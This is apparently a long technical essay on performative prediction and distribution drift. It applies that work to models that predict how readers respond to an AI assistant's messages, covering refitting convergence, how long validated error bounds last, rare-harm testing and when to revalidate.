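The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a response, for example by squared error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it best fits the data its own deployment produces, so refitting it on those data gives the same model.

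These two aims can conflict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is 1 or −1, an event happens with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is 1, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model's probabilities are less accurate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes individual cases easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, to distinguish it from learning.

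A verifier needs accurate shares, so a developer should aim for a stable reader model rather than an optimal one. Minimizing performative risk would reward the reader model for making people more predictable, and readers would be perfectly predictable if they all accepted every answer without checking.

Stability is also easier to test than optimality. The developer can collect responses under current conditions, refit the model and see whether it changes. To test optimality, the developer would have to know how readers would have responded under every model it didn't deploy.

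### When repeated refitting settles

Developers usually deal with drift by refitting on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under three conditions this leads to a stable point. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upward at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature γ. It must be β-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. And the distribution map must be ε-sensitive, with

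ε < γ/β.

Repeated refitting then converges to a unique stable point, and each refit multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5 and the first model is 8 units away, the model is at most 0.25 units away after five refits.

If two reader models are a distance d apart, deploying them produces data that differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a change in slope moves its minimum, so with curvature γ the two best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each refit brings any two models closer together, and repeated refitting leads to the same model wherever the developer starts.

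If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. For a reader model, this could mean that everyone ignores a warning once the assistant uses it everywhere and heeds it once the assistant uses it rarely. The refitted prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and each time it is completely wrong about how readers then respond. No stable point exists because the response jumps at ½, which breaks the line in Simon's argument.

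The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the whole distribution of responses. With a finite sample, the paper's guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and the number of responses needed at each refit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Texts and personal histories have so many dimensions that the finite-sample guarantee offers little practical assurance about a reader model.

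### One share, refitted again and again

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a simpler case that one can follow by hand. The average outcome is a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the deployed prediction. Hardt writes the coefficient as β, but here it is b to avoid confusion with smoothness. With squared error and enough data, the new fit equals the average outcome, so

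new prediction = signal + b × old prediction.

Suppose the reader model predicts the share of readers who will open the source an answer cites. When the prediction is higher, the verifier approves more answers that depend on readers checking the source themselves. If the assistant sent no such answers, 30% of readers would open a source when they saw one, so the signal is 0.30. b is positive if seeing sources every day builds a habit of checking them, and negative if it makes people tired of them.

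With b = 0.4, the first model, fitted before deployment, predicts that 0.30 of readers will check. After deployment, 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42 of them do. As the developer keeps refitting the model, its predictions run 0.30, 0.42, 0.468, 0.487 and so on toward 0.50. At 0.50, the prediction equals the share of readers who check, since 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50. In general, the stable prediction is signal/(1 − b).

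With b = −0.6, successive fits are 0.30, 0.12, 0.228, 0.163 and 0.202, oscillating around a stable value of 0.1875. A validation just before the first deployment would find no error. Once readers have reacted, only 12% check their sources, so the model's estimate is 18 points too high, which is dangerous if the verifier relies on those checks. The next model's estimate is almost 11 points too low, and the verifier would probably block safe answers.

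For squared error, γ and β are equal, so Perdomo and colleagues' condition becomes ε < 1. This agrees with the linear model, where the fits converge if b is between −1 and 1. If b were 1.2 and the signal 0.10, the fits would rise to 0.22, 0.36 and 0.54, and eventually the formula would give a share above 100%.

Hardt controls such strong feedback by adding a penalty δ for large predictions, which divides each new fit by 1 + δ. The fits then converge if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b = 1.2, a signal of 0.10 and δ = 1, they settle at 0.125. But the actual share at that point is 0.10 + 1.2 × 0.125 = 0.25, twice the prediction. If this were the share of readers who respond dangerously and the rule allowed at most 20%, the verifier would approve messages that break the rule.

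Hardt accepts this limitation and concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of alternatives by the stable signal, while their absolute values depend on the feedback. Chatbot Arena's voters behaved somewhat similarly in 2024, when they rejected more answers but their ranking of models held. But a safety rule usually depends on the absolute share, and even the ranking can change if feedback differs between messages. Suppose one message has a signal of 0.30 and b = 0.1, and another has a signal of 0.25 and b = 0.5. Their stable values are 0.33 and 0.50, which reverses their order.

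### Measuring the feedback from two refits

In the linear model, two refits are enough to calculate b. The fits 0.30, 0.42 and 0.468 differ by 0.12 and then 0.048, so b is 0.048/0.12 = 0.4. The signal is then 0.42 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.30, and the stable prediction is 0.30/(1 − 0.4) = 0.50. A developer could skip the remaining refits and deploy a model that predicts 0.50.

This method fails if the signal or b changes between the two refits. Suppose b is still 0.4, but a news story about invented references raises the signal from 0.30 to 0.33 before the second refit. The third fit is then 0.498 instead of 0.468, and the ratio of the changes is 0.65. The developer would calculate a stable share of 0.64, when the true share is now 0.55. If instead the signal stayed constant and b fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the ratio would be 0.05, far from either value of b. Hardt shows that without further assumptions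 about how the signal and the feedback change, the ratio no longer identifies b.

Sampling error also causes problems, because the developer deploys the erroneous fit and readers then react to it. If the survey behind the second fit has 1,000 respondents, an error of 1.6 points would be ordinary. An overestimate of that size would lower the estimate of b from 0.4 to 0.28, and an equal underestimate would raise it to 0.55, even if the next survey were perfect. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how an error in one refit affects the next. In their experiments, which included a system that learns which language model to send a question to, ordinary confidence regions contained the stable point much less often than their nominal rate. Gao and colleagues correct for this by deliberately varying the deployed model slightly and measuring how the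 data change. For a reader model, that would mean approving slightly different messages for different groups of people.

A developer might also save money by adding simulated responses to the human ones at each refit. Hardt analyzes language models trained on such a mixture. If 80% of each new dataset comes from the previous model and 20% from people whose behavior is stable, each refit leaves 80% of the previous error, so ten refits would cut an error of 10 points to about 1.1. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the error falls far more slowly, and halving it eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by 32. With no new human data, the model doesn't change at all, and the developer could mistake a complete lack of new information for stability.

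### Readers who react slowly

So far, readers have adapted fully before each refit. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed model. In one of their examples,

new distribution = (1 − δ) × previous distribution + δ × D(θ),

where δ now stands for the speed of the reaction. If δ is 0.2 and each step is a month, readers close 20% of the remaining gap every month. A check after one month finds a fifth of the eventual change, a check after six months about 74%, and a check after a year about 93%.

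In the example with b = −0.6, the share of readers who check sources will eventually fall from 30% to 12% if the developer keeps the first model. After one month it has fallen only to 26.4%. The developer measures an error of 3.6 points and might reasonably conclude that readers hardly react to the assistant, although the share will fall another 14.4 points.

With monthly refitting, the predictions would run 0.30, 0.264, 0.240 and so on, falling smoothly toward the same stable value of 0.1875 instead of swinging around it. The slow reaction dampens the swings, but it also distorts the measurement of feedback. The ratio of the first two changes is 0.68, so a developer who assumed that readers adapt at once would conclude that the feedback is positive when it is negative. The calculated stable share would still be correct, because the slow process also settles at 0.1875.

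The general theorem of Brown and colleagues covers many other kinds of memory but needs a stricter condition. Their ε limits the reaction to the previous distribution as well as to the model, and it must be below γ/(γ + β). For squared error, that means below ½ instead of 1, and they give an example in which refitting fails to converge for any ε above ½.

They also studied a developer who waits for readers to settle before refitting the model. In a simulation of loan applicants, some groups reacted to the newest model and others to older ones. Waiting for the slowest group required fewer refits when applicants reacted weakly or moderately, but reaching the stable point always took longer. With a reader model, waiting also means that people keep receiving messages approved using a model the developer expects to be wrong.

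Nobody knows how long a developer would have to wait for readers to settle. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's model behaves. They know of no solution for cases where a method needs many real deployments and each takes a long time to settle. Readers of AI text may be such a case. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, so a check after two weeks would have missed it.

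### When the rest of the world is moving too

Readers also change because of other companies' assistants, news and new laws. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine this outside drift with performative drift in one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ.

At time t, a share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution Pₜ, which the deployed model does not affect. The rest comes from readers reacting to the model. If αₜ is 0, all drift is performative, meaning the model causes it, and if αₜ is 1, the developer has no influence on readers.

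Since only a share 1 − α of the data reacts to the model, refitting can cope with stronger feedback. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues relaxes to

ε < γ / ((1 − α_min) · β),

where α_min is the smallest value that α takes over the period. In the linear example, α = 0.5 would halve a feedback of 1.2 to 0.6, and fits that used to grow without limit would converge.

However, the stable point they would converge toward may move, because it changes whenever the outside distribution does. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure regret, the total extra loss over time compared with deploying the current stable model at every step. Regret is at most a constant times the initial distance from the stable point plus the path length, which is the total distance the stable point travels. The path gets longer when the outside distribution changes quickly, makes up more of the data, or varies in its share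 of the data.

A bound on total regret does not establish that the model is accurate on any particular day. Suppose b is 0.4 and outside drift raises the stable share by two points between refits. After a while, each newly deployed model stays 3.3 points below the current stable share, and its predictions for current readers are always two points too low. If this were the share who respond dangerously, every refit would be too optimistic by the same amount, and refitting more often would help only because the target would have less time to move. (How much old data each refit should use is a separate question.)

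Lee and Zrnic tested this on the credit records of 30,000 people, with simulations of how they would react to the bank's model. When the outside group changed at random every round, a larger outside share led to more regret. When the outside group stayed the same, regret fell as the outside share grew, and was lowest when all the data came from outside.

For a small developer with one assistant among hundreds, α is probably close to 1. Its own feedback hardly matters, but its readers can change whenever a larger company releases a new model. A developer with a billion users has a smaller α and must account for its own feedback. It also has some control over the drift, because it can slow changes to its own assistant. Size is only a rough guide. A small companion app that people talk to for hours a day may shape its users' responses more than a huge search assistant that people consult twice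 a week.

The formula assumes that other developers act independently of the one refitting its model. Suppose twenty companies each have a twentieth of the market and use similar reader models. Each would calculate α = 0.95 and attribute nearly all drift to the outside world. But if the same reassuring phrase passes all twenty models, readers tire of it as quickly as if a single company had sent every message. The companies then refit on similar data and may all drop the phrase together. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Piliouras and Yu on several developers who share one population, in which the models can settle or behave chaotically, depending on conditions.

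### Readers who change what they ask

An assistant can also change the questions people bring to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two assistants that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the second writes excellent ones far more often. On difficult requests, the second produces a usable draft 70% of the time, against 30% for the first. People who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, while those who get a merely usable one return with another routine request. In the second round, the better assistant therefore receives mostly difficult requests and produces a usable draft 72.2% of the time, against 83.3% for the worse one.

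The second assistant does better in an offline test, where both assistants answer the same requests, but the first does better in a live experiment that randomly assigns people to an assistant and counts successes. Li proves that the two methods estimate different quantities in general, so a larger sample would not resolve the disagreement.

A health assistant could have the same problem. If it handles sore throats well, people may start asking it about chest pain, and the overall share of dangerous responses could rise even if its answer to every question is safer than a rival's. As with the headache and heartburn replies, only the mix of questions has changed, but here the assistant caused the change. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests alongside performance on each kind of task, which would show such a shift.

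Longer experiments can make the difference between two assistants harder to estimate. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how sensitive people's prompts are to the assistant's answers by how sensitive its answers are to their prompts. If the product is below 1, the variance of the estimated difference falls as conversations get longer. If it is exactly 1, the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and above 1 it grows exponentially, because a small chance event early in a conversation affects everything that follows.

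The people who answer a developer's surveys may also react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect the sample, the population or both. In their worst case, the sample fulfills the predictions while the population does the opposite. With b = −0.6, for example, 30% of a panel of loyal users might keep checking sources, as predicted, while the share among all readers falls to 12%. Validation against the panel would show no error, and refitting the model on the panel's answers would not change it.

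### Do the theorems apply to a reader model?

Today's simulators of people are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters, so the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial solution. It requires the loss to be convex only in the model's predictions, which is true of squared error, but it needs a stronger assumption about how smoothly the data change with those predictions. Under these assumptions, it proves that refitting converges to a small neighborhood of a stable model, or to a single set of predictions if the set of functions the network can represent is convex.

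That assumption is hard to reconcile with a verifier that applies a fixed limit. Under the 5% rule, the verifier approves a message with a predicted 4.9% of dangerous responses and blocks one with 5.1%. Suppose 3% of readers who get the stroke reply stay at home when its closing line is rare, and 7% do when the assistant uses the line all the time. If the model predicts 3%, the verifier approves the line, the assistant uses it constantly, and the true share rises to 7%. The refitted model then predicts 7%, so the verifier blocks the line. Readers gradually forget their irritation with it, a new survey finds 3%, and the cycle starts again. This cycle has no stable point, however good the neural network is.

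Making the approval gradual would restore a stable point. The developer could use the line in all suitable replies at a predicted 3%, in none at 5%, and in proportion between those limits. At a predicted 4.33%, the assistant would use the line a third of the time, and 4.33% of those who received it would stay at home, as predicted. Full refits would still swing between 3% and 7%, because readers react too strongly. But if the developer moved the prediction only a third of the way from 3% toward the new result of 7%, it would reach 4.33% in one step. To choose the right fraction, the developer would need to know how strongly readers react.

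There are no such measurements for reader models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has collected a distribution map from real deployments for any kind of model. Each deployment reveals the map at only one point, and deploying many models would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. The loan experiments of Perdomo and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Lee and Zrnic all add an invented reaction to real financial records. These experiments can confirm that the mathematics works, but they offer no evidence about how strongly readers react to an assistant.

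Randomized trials provide some of the missing evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and measured how the two groups' preferences for advice diverged. Estimating ε from such a result would also require knowing how different two reader models must be before a verifier approves one assistant rather than the other, which nobody has measured. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed response map exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and they recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

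### Accurate predictions about more credulous readers

Even if refitting converges, a stable reader model can be accurate about readers who have become worse off. In the example with b = −0.6, the share who check their sources settles at 18.75%. The model then predicts that share exactly, so a new validation finds no error and another refit changes nothing. But 30% would have checked if the assistant had never sent answers that relied on readers checking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model produces there never contradict it.

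The verifier would still offer some protection. If the reader model reflects the fact that most people no longer check claims, it will predict more harm from a false one, so the verifier should block more drafts that contain one. As long as the prediction is accurate, each approved message can still satisfy the 5% rule. But the same readers also receive unverified messages from other assistants, advertisers and swindlers, and they may have lost the habit of checking those too. A rule that limits the immediate harm of each message would not cover this damage. To cover it, the specification would have to limit how much the assistant may change its readers over time, and the developer would need a comparison group of people who do not use the assistant.

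## How long does a validated error bound last?

Validating a reader model bounds its error on the day of the test, but the bound weakens as readers' responses drift. If we know a limit on how fast readers change, we can calculate how long the bound remains good enough.

### Four months for a common response

Suppose a rule allows at most 10% of readers to ignore a certain kind of advice, and the verifier has proved that at most 5% will ignore it under the reader model. The rule holds if the model's predictions are within 0.05 of readers' actual responses in total variation distance. This 0.05 is the error budget, e. The developer validates the model and finds that the distance is at most e₀ = 0.03.

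Suppose also that readers' responses to the same messages drift by at most Δ a month. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do. The distance from the model to the readers of a later month is therefore at most the distance on the day of the test plus the distance readers have moved since:

error after t months ≤ e₀ + Δt.

The validity period ends when the right-hand side reaches the budget:

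validity period = (e − e₀)/Δ.

If Δ is 0.005, the period is (0.05 − 0.03)/0.005 = 4 months. It would be 8 months if e₀ were 0.01, and only 10 months even if the model had no error on the day of the test.

After four months the rule may still hold, but the old validation no longer shows that it does. The formula allows for the worst case, in which every month's change goes in the same direction. Real drift can reverse, as it did with "delve". *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) constructs a distribution that changes by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ from its current state. Readers who are slightly more careless on weekends than on weekdays would behave like this. For them, a developer could replace the sum of all the changes with the largest distance from the starting point, but only if the developer had good reason to expect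 the pattern to continue.

### Seven hours or fourteen months for a rare harm

Now suppose the rule limits a serious harm to 1 in 10,000 readers, and validation shows that the current rate is at most 0.5 in 10,000. The remaining budget is 0.00005. At the same drift of 0.005 a month, the validity period is 0.01 months, or about seven hours.

The period is so short because a bound on total variation distance doesn't specify which responses change. The bound allows half a percentage point of probability to move each month, and in the worst case all of it moves to the harm. The rate of harm would then rise in one month from 0.5 to 50.5 in 10,000.

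A developer could instead assume that the probability of the harm itself grows by at most 5% a month, compounded continuously. After t months the rate is then at most 0.5 × e^(0.05t) in 10,000 (here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the budget). It reaches the limit when it has doubled:

validity period = ln(2)/0.05 ≈ 14 months.

The test result is the same in both cases, but the validity period differs by a factor of about 1,400.

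The 5% assumption is the weaker of the two for common responses, since a response that half of readers give could gain 2.5 percentage points in a month. The two assumptions allow the same monthly change for a response with a probability of 10%. For rarer responses, the 5% assumption is stricter and also harder to check. To measure a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 with a standard error of 5% of that rate, a developer would need to observe about 400 harmful responses, which would take around 8 million trials.

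Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, explain mathematically why rare events need a stronger assumption. They study how much an event's probability changes, as a fraction of that probability, when a parameter of the distribution changes. If the parameter is time, each possible response has a growth rate, and a harm's growth rate is the average over the responses that count as harmful. A standard bound on this rate uses only the variance of growth rates across all responses, and it loosens in proportion to 1/√P as the event's probability P falls. The factor 1/√P is about 141 for a harm at 0.5 in 10,000, compared with less than 6 for a response at 3%.

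Dupuis and colleagues' bound uses the whole distribution of growth rates, including the extremes. If the growth rates follow a normal distribution, the factor for the same rare harm is only about 4.5. If no single response can grow by more than 5% a month, no event can either, however rare. The 14 months would then be safe for any harm at that level.

One way to justify such an assumption is to break the harm into parts that are common enough to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 people who ask about a headache with disturbed vision are having a stroke, and that 1% of those people stay at home after the assistant's reply. The harm then has a probability of 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.5 in 10,000. Getting used to AI doesn't cause strokes, so it can change only the 1%. If that figure rises by at most half a percentage point a month, it takes at least two months to reach 2%,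 where the harm reaches its limit. That is much longer than seven hours, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about relative growth. But the half-point limit has to hold among people who are having a stroke, who may change differently from other readers. The mix of people who ask the question must also stay the same.

A long record of the harm itself could also help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. In 0.018% of them, someone seemed to have acted on the AI's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. In 0.048%, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. These are probably underestimates, because many people never return to the conversation to describe what happened. Even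 with so much data, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.016% to 0.021%. If the rate grew by 5% a month, it would take three months to rise from the estimate to the top of that interval.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for such harms rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. Signs of actual harm also became more common that summer, then declined. A shift toward riskier topics did not fully explain the trend, and the researchers couldn't tell how much was due to new models, different users or people becoming more open with the AI. A growth rate estimated from data before June would have been too low for the months that followed.

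### A model that could fail on any day

Dalrymple and colleagues give a different formula, for a world model that is either right or wrong at each step. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then we should believe that the system will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If a step is a day and ε is 0.001, this confidence drops below 95% after 52 days and is 0.999^365 ≈ 69% after a year. The remaining 31% is the probability that the proof stops applying at some point in the year, which may or may not lead to harm.

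The formula holds if a model that has been right so far has at most an ε chance of failing on any given day. If ε limits only each day's overall chance of failure, and failures on different days can be related in any way, the guaranteed confidence after a year with ε = 0.001 is 1 − 365 × 0.001, or 63.5%.

For a reader model, a constant ε is probably too optimistic, because a model fitted in January is more likely to be wrong about readers in December than in February. If ε started at 0.001 a day and rose by 0.001 every month, the confidence after a year would be about 9%. Failure statistics for self-driving cars have a similar problem. They often assume a constant failure rate per mile and independence between miles, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing environments can break these assumptions.

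The validity period depends on how large the model's error could have become, while (1 − ε)^n depends on how likely the model is to have failed at all. A developer could estimate Δ by showing the same texts to new readers, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure ε.

### What measured rates would imply

Nobody has measured Δ for a deployed reader model. But we can illustrate the time scales with some measured changes in how people use and judge AI, assuming the same remaining budget of two percentage points as in the four-month example.

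Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that the share of simple look-ups on Bing Copilot fell by 13.2 percentage points in about six months, or 2.2 points a month. The total variation distance between two mixes of tasks is at least as large as the change in any one task's share, so the mix drifted at least this fast. A two-point margin for drift would have lasted four weeks at most. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that information inquiries on M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, fell from 38% to 33% of requests over 114 days in 2025. At that rate, a two-point margin would last six or seven weeks at most. Both figures describe what people ask for, not how they respond to an answer, so a guarantee that applies to each message separately could still hold under this kind of drift.

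The Chatbot Arena votes are closer to the data the formula requires, because they are judgments of unchanged models. Rejections rose by 1.71 points a month, so a two-point margin would have lasted about five weeks. Different versions of the analysis give estimates of three to nine weeks.

Some responses change over sessions rather than calendar months. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the difference in how engaging people found warm and cold versions of the same AI shrank by about 0.36 points per session, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a developer can tolerate an error of 3 points, a prediction fitted to the first session lasts about eight sessions, or less than two weeks of weekday use. People who talked about personal matters were more comfortable sharing personal information than people who talked about policy. That difference grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth,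 so a prediction of it would have stayed within 3 points for about 12 days. But the difference in helpfulness between warm and cold AI showed no clear change, so a prediction of it might have lasted the whole month. One reader model can therefore have several validity periods, and a guarantee that depends on several responses lasts only as long as the shortest of their validity periods.

These are all average rates from the past, whereas Δ has to be a limit on future change. If a developer set Δ to an average, readers would change faster than Δ in some months.

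### Thirty thousand trials without a harm

The calculation for the rare harm started from a validated rate of 0.5 in 10,000. Even establishing such a rate takes a lot of data. If a harm has probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

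*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses this formula for fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials if no harm occurs, or about 47,000 in total if one does. For 99.99% confidence, a test with no harms needs about 92,000 trials.

A safe assistant can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.5 in 10,000, which is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without causing a harm. To show that the rate is below 0.5 in 10,000, the developer needs about 60,000 trials with no harms. Even an assistant with a true rate of 0.1 in 10,000 would have a 45% chance of causing at least one harm in that many trials.

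For a reader model, a trial means showing a message to a person and finding out what they did. Simulated readers cannot replace these people, because the test is meant to check the simulator.

### Why old data stop helping

A developer might pool several years of surveys to reach 60,000 trials. But if readers have drifted, the older surveys describe people who now respond differently. Learning theorists have studied how much old data to use in such cases since the early 1990s.

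Suppose responses arrive one at a time, and the distribution moves by at most Δ from each response to the next. Δ is now the drift per observation rather than per month. If 1,000 responses arrive each month, a monthly drift of 0.005 becomes 0.000005 per response. The developer uses only the latest r responses, which leads to two kinds of error. The sampling error is of order √(d/r), where d measures how complicated the thing to be learned is. The drift error is at most Δr, because the oldest response in the window is about r steps out of date. Leaving out constants, the total is

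√(d/r) + Δr.

A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the drift error. The total error is smallest at a window of r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 × (dΔ)^(1/3).

To estimate a single share, we can set d = 1, since √(1/r) is roughly the usual 95% margin of error for a share near one half. With 1,000 responses a month and a drift of half a point a month, the best window is about 2,200 responses, or a little over two months. The total error is at most about 3.2 points. That bound would be 4.7 points with the latest 500 responses, mostly from sampling, and 6 points with the latest 10,000, mostly from drift.

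Collecting responses faster can reduce the 3.2-point error, but adding older data can't. With 10,000 responses a month, the best window is the latest month, and the error falls to 1.5 points. The error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the collection rate, so halving it requires collecting responses eight times as fast.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies this reasoning to testing one fixed model, which is what revalidation does. The method doesn't need d because it estimates only one number, the model's average error. Refitting is harder because the developer has to learn a whole model from the same data. If d were 1,000, the error would be ten times as large, or 32 points in the example. Neural networks usually learn better than such worst-case bounds suggest, but a developer can't base a guarantee on that.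 So under the same drift, finding out that a reader model is outdated takes much less data than replacing it with one that provably works.

No method can remove this limit in general. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, considers how to estimate the probabilities of k possible responses. With error measured in total variation distance, the best window is of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). For any method, some pattern of drift makes the error at least this large. Without drift, the error would shrink toward zero as data accumulated. Mazzetto's method does better when most of the probability is concentrated on a few responses. It also allows for responses that nobody gave before, which would be useful if readers started reacting to messages in ways the original survey didn't list.

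The limit is lower if people are more predictable. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error above the unavoidable minimum can fall to order √(dΔ) when each response deviates from a fixed rule with a probability clearly below one half. With d = 1 and Δ = 0.000005, that is about 0.2 points instead of 1.7, ignoring constants. However, the paper also gives evidence that, for simple linear classifiers, any algorithm fast enough to be practical still has an error of order Δ^(1/3). The result is also about predicting each person's most likely response. If most people always follow the advice, a reader model could do that perfectly by predicting that everyone will, and still not help estimate how many won't.

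### Choosing the window when the drift is unknown

To calculate the best window, the developer needs to know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a nearly optimal window without it. Their method starts with only the latest response. At each step, it compares the estimate from the latest r responses with the estimate from the latest 2r. If sampling error can explain the difference, the method doubles the window. Otherwise, readers must have changed during the longer window, so the method stops and keeps the latest r.

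Suppose 8% of the latest 1,000 readers ignored the advice, and so did 8% of the latest 2,000, but only 5% of the latest 4,000. Ignoring the advice seems to have become more common, and a developer would probably want to stop at 2,000. But the proof requires a higher threshold, so the method stops only when the difference is more than four times the bound on sampling error. If that bound is √(1/r) for r responses, the threshold at 2,000 is about nine percentage points, and the method would continue despite the three-point difference.

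With high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant multiple of the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term. But the constant in the proof is around 20, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer with an error budget of five points. The method also requires independent responses. Comparing two windows takes one subtraction when the developer is estimating a single share. To refit a model, the developer would have to find the largest difference between the windows over everything the model could learn, which is computationally hard for many kinds of models.

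Han and colleagues' method may be more practical for revalidation. It compares each window with all the shorter ones and calculates the margin of error from the observed variation, which is small when a harm is rare. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, a technique for separating a signal from noise, to reach optimal error rates without choosing a window.

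*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which is about checking that an updated model is no worse than the old one, used simulations to compare confidence intervals based on all the data so far with intervals restarted every 2,000 observations. Both kinds were supposed to miss their target at most 5% of the time. Under gradual drift, the intervals based on all the data missed a moving target 6.3% of the time, while the restarted ones missed the average of their own window only 0.01% of the time. When the drift came in sudden bursts, the miss rates were 15.6% and 6.5%. The restarted intervals still exceeded the 5% limit because some bursts were shorter than the window.

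All these methods estimate how well past data describe readers today, but they can't predict how much readers will change next month. If readers' responses have been stable for a year, the method of Mazzetto and Upfal will use a long window and give a precise estimate, even if a popular new assistant is about to change what people expect. To turn that estimate into a validity period, the developer still has to assume a limit on future drift.

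### When the evidence expires first

So far, the validity period has started from a test that takes no time. If responses arrive evenly over T months, they are on average T/2 months old when the test ends, and drift may already have added ΔT/2 to the error. The time left at the end of the test is therefore

(e − e₀)/Δ − T/2.

If collecting the evidence takes more than twice the validity period, the bound expires before the test is over. In the example with a common response, a two-month survey would leave three of the four months of validity. For the rare harm, a developer who could follow up 1,000 people a day would need two months to run 60,000 trials. If the harm's probability grows by at most 5% a month, the result would then remain valid for about another 13 months. But if the only known limit is that the probability drifts by at most half a percentage point a month, the test would have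 to finish within 15 hours to be of any use.

Developers of self-driving cars have faced this problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, and Waymo had covered about 20 million at the time. Any change to the car's code would invalidate the evidence. A car company decides when to change its code, but the developers of a reader model get no notice when readers change.

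A very popular assistant could collect responses much faster. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot, 60,000 conversations take less than a minute. But the developer can seldom tell from a conversation log whether someone with stroke symptoms went to hospital. If the developer asks people two days later, a bound that lasts seven hours would expire before the first answer came in, however many people took part.

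## How can an outdated reader model be detected in use?

A reader model's validity period depends on an assumed limit on drift. Readers may change faster than that, so the developer has to keep checking the model after deploying it. The developer can revalidate it on a schedule, such as every three months, or only after a signal, such as a rise in the model's errors. Most experiments on this choice concern refitting rather than revalidation, and their results conflict.

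### Fixed schedules and triggers

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which a simple classifier could be refitted only a limited number of times. One policy spread the refits evenly over time. Another refitted whenever the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older errors with newer ones. On synthetic data that changed gradually, the fixed schedule reached 71.2% accuracy after the change began, against 61.4% for the threshold and 55.2% for ADWIN. It was also about nine points more accurate when the change was abrupt. The threshold did slightly better when the data kept switching between two states, but that difference could be due to chance.

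The threshold policy refitted too readily, making about two thirds to three quarters of its refits in response to random fluctuations before anything had changed. ADWIN responded too little to gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget, because errors that rise slowly never differ sharply from one stretch of data to the next. Rejections on Chatbot Arena also rose gradually.

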